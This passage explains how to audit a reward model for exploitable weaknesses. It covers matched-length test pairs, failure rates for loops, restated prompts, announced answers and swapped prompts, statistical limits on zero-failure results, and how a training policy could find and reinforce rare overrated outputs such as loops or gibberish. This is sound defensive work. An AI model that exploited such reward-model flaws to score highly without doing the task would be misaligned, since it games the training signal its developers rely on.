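Matching the lengths keeps a general preference for long or short responses from determining the result. A response that only announces an answer can't be as long as a full one, so it should be compared with the brief good answer instead. A harder version of the swapped prompts would, as in RewardBench 2, use answers to a slightly altered request, such as a request for five career-change ideas.

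The reward model then scores every response in the same format that training will use, including the end-of-response marker. A test counts as a failure if the bad response scores at least as high as the good one. Each test compares rewards only within a prompt, so differences in baseline reward between prompts don't affect the result. As a control, the developer can score a paraphrase of each good answer, which should beat the original about half the time.

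Suppose an audit tests 1,000 responses of each type and finds no failures among the loops, 4 among the restated prompts, 31 among the announced answers and 12 among the swapped prompts (these numbers are made up). The average failure rate is about 1.2%, but the developer should report the four rates separately, because a policy in training can exploit a single weakness. The developer should address the announced answers first, since they have the highest failure rate, at 3.1%. People should also check a sample of the failures, because restating a message is sometimes a reasonable reply.

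The absence of failures among the loops doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 tests is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

A reward model that overrates 0.3% of loops would therefore still pass the audit one time in 20, and one that overrates 0.1% would pass 37% of the time. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take about 30,000 tests. The tests also have to be independent. If the developer makes ten loops for each of 100 prompts, and the reward model gives all ten loops for a prompt similar scores, the audit has only 100 independent tests and the limit rises to about 3%.

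A rate of 0.3% can matter in training. A run that samples 512 responses per step for 600 steps produces 307,200 responses. If 1% of them are loops and 0.3% of those loops outscore a good answer, the run will produce about nine high-scoring loops, and training could reinforce each of them.

The limit also applies only to text produced in the same way as the text tested. Zhang and colleagues tested the Skywork Llama model on 800 random strings, and it scored none of them above GPT-5's answer. If those tests were independent, the failure rate for random strings is below about 0.4%. Yet the same model overrated nearly all the gibberish from their searches.
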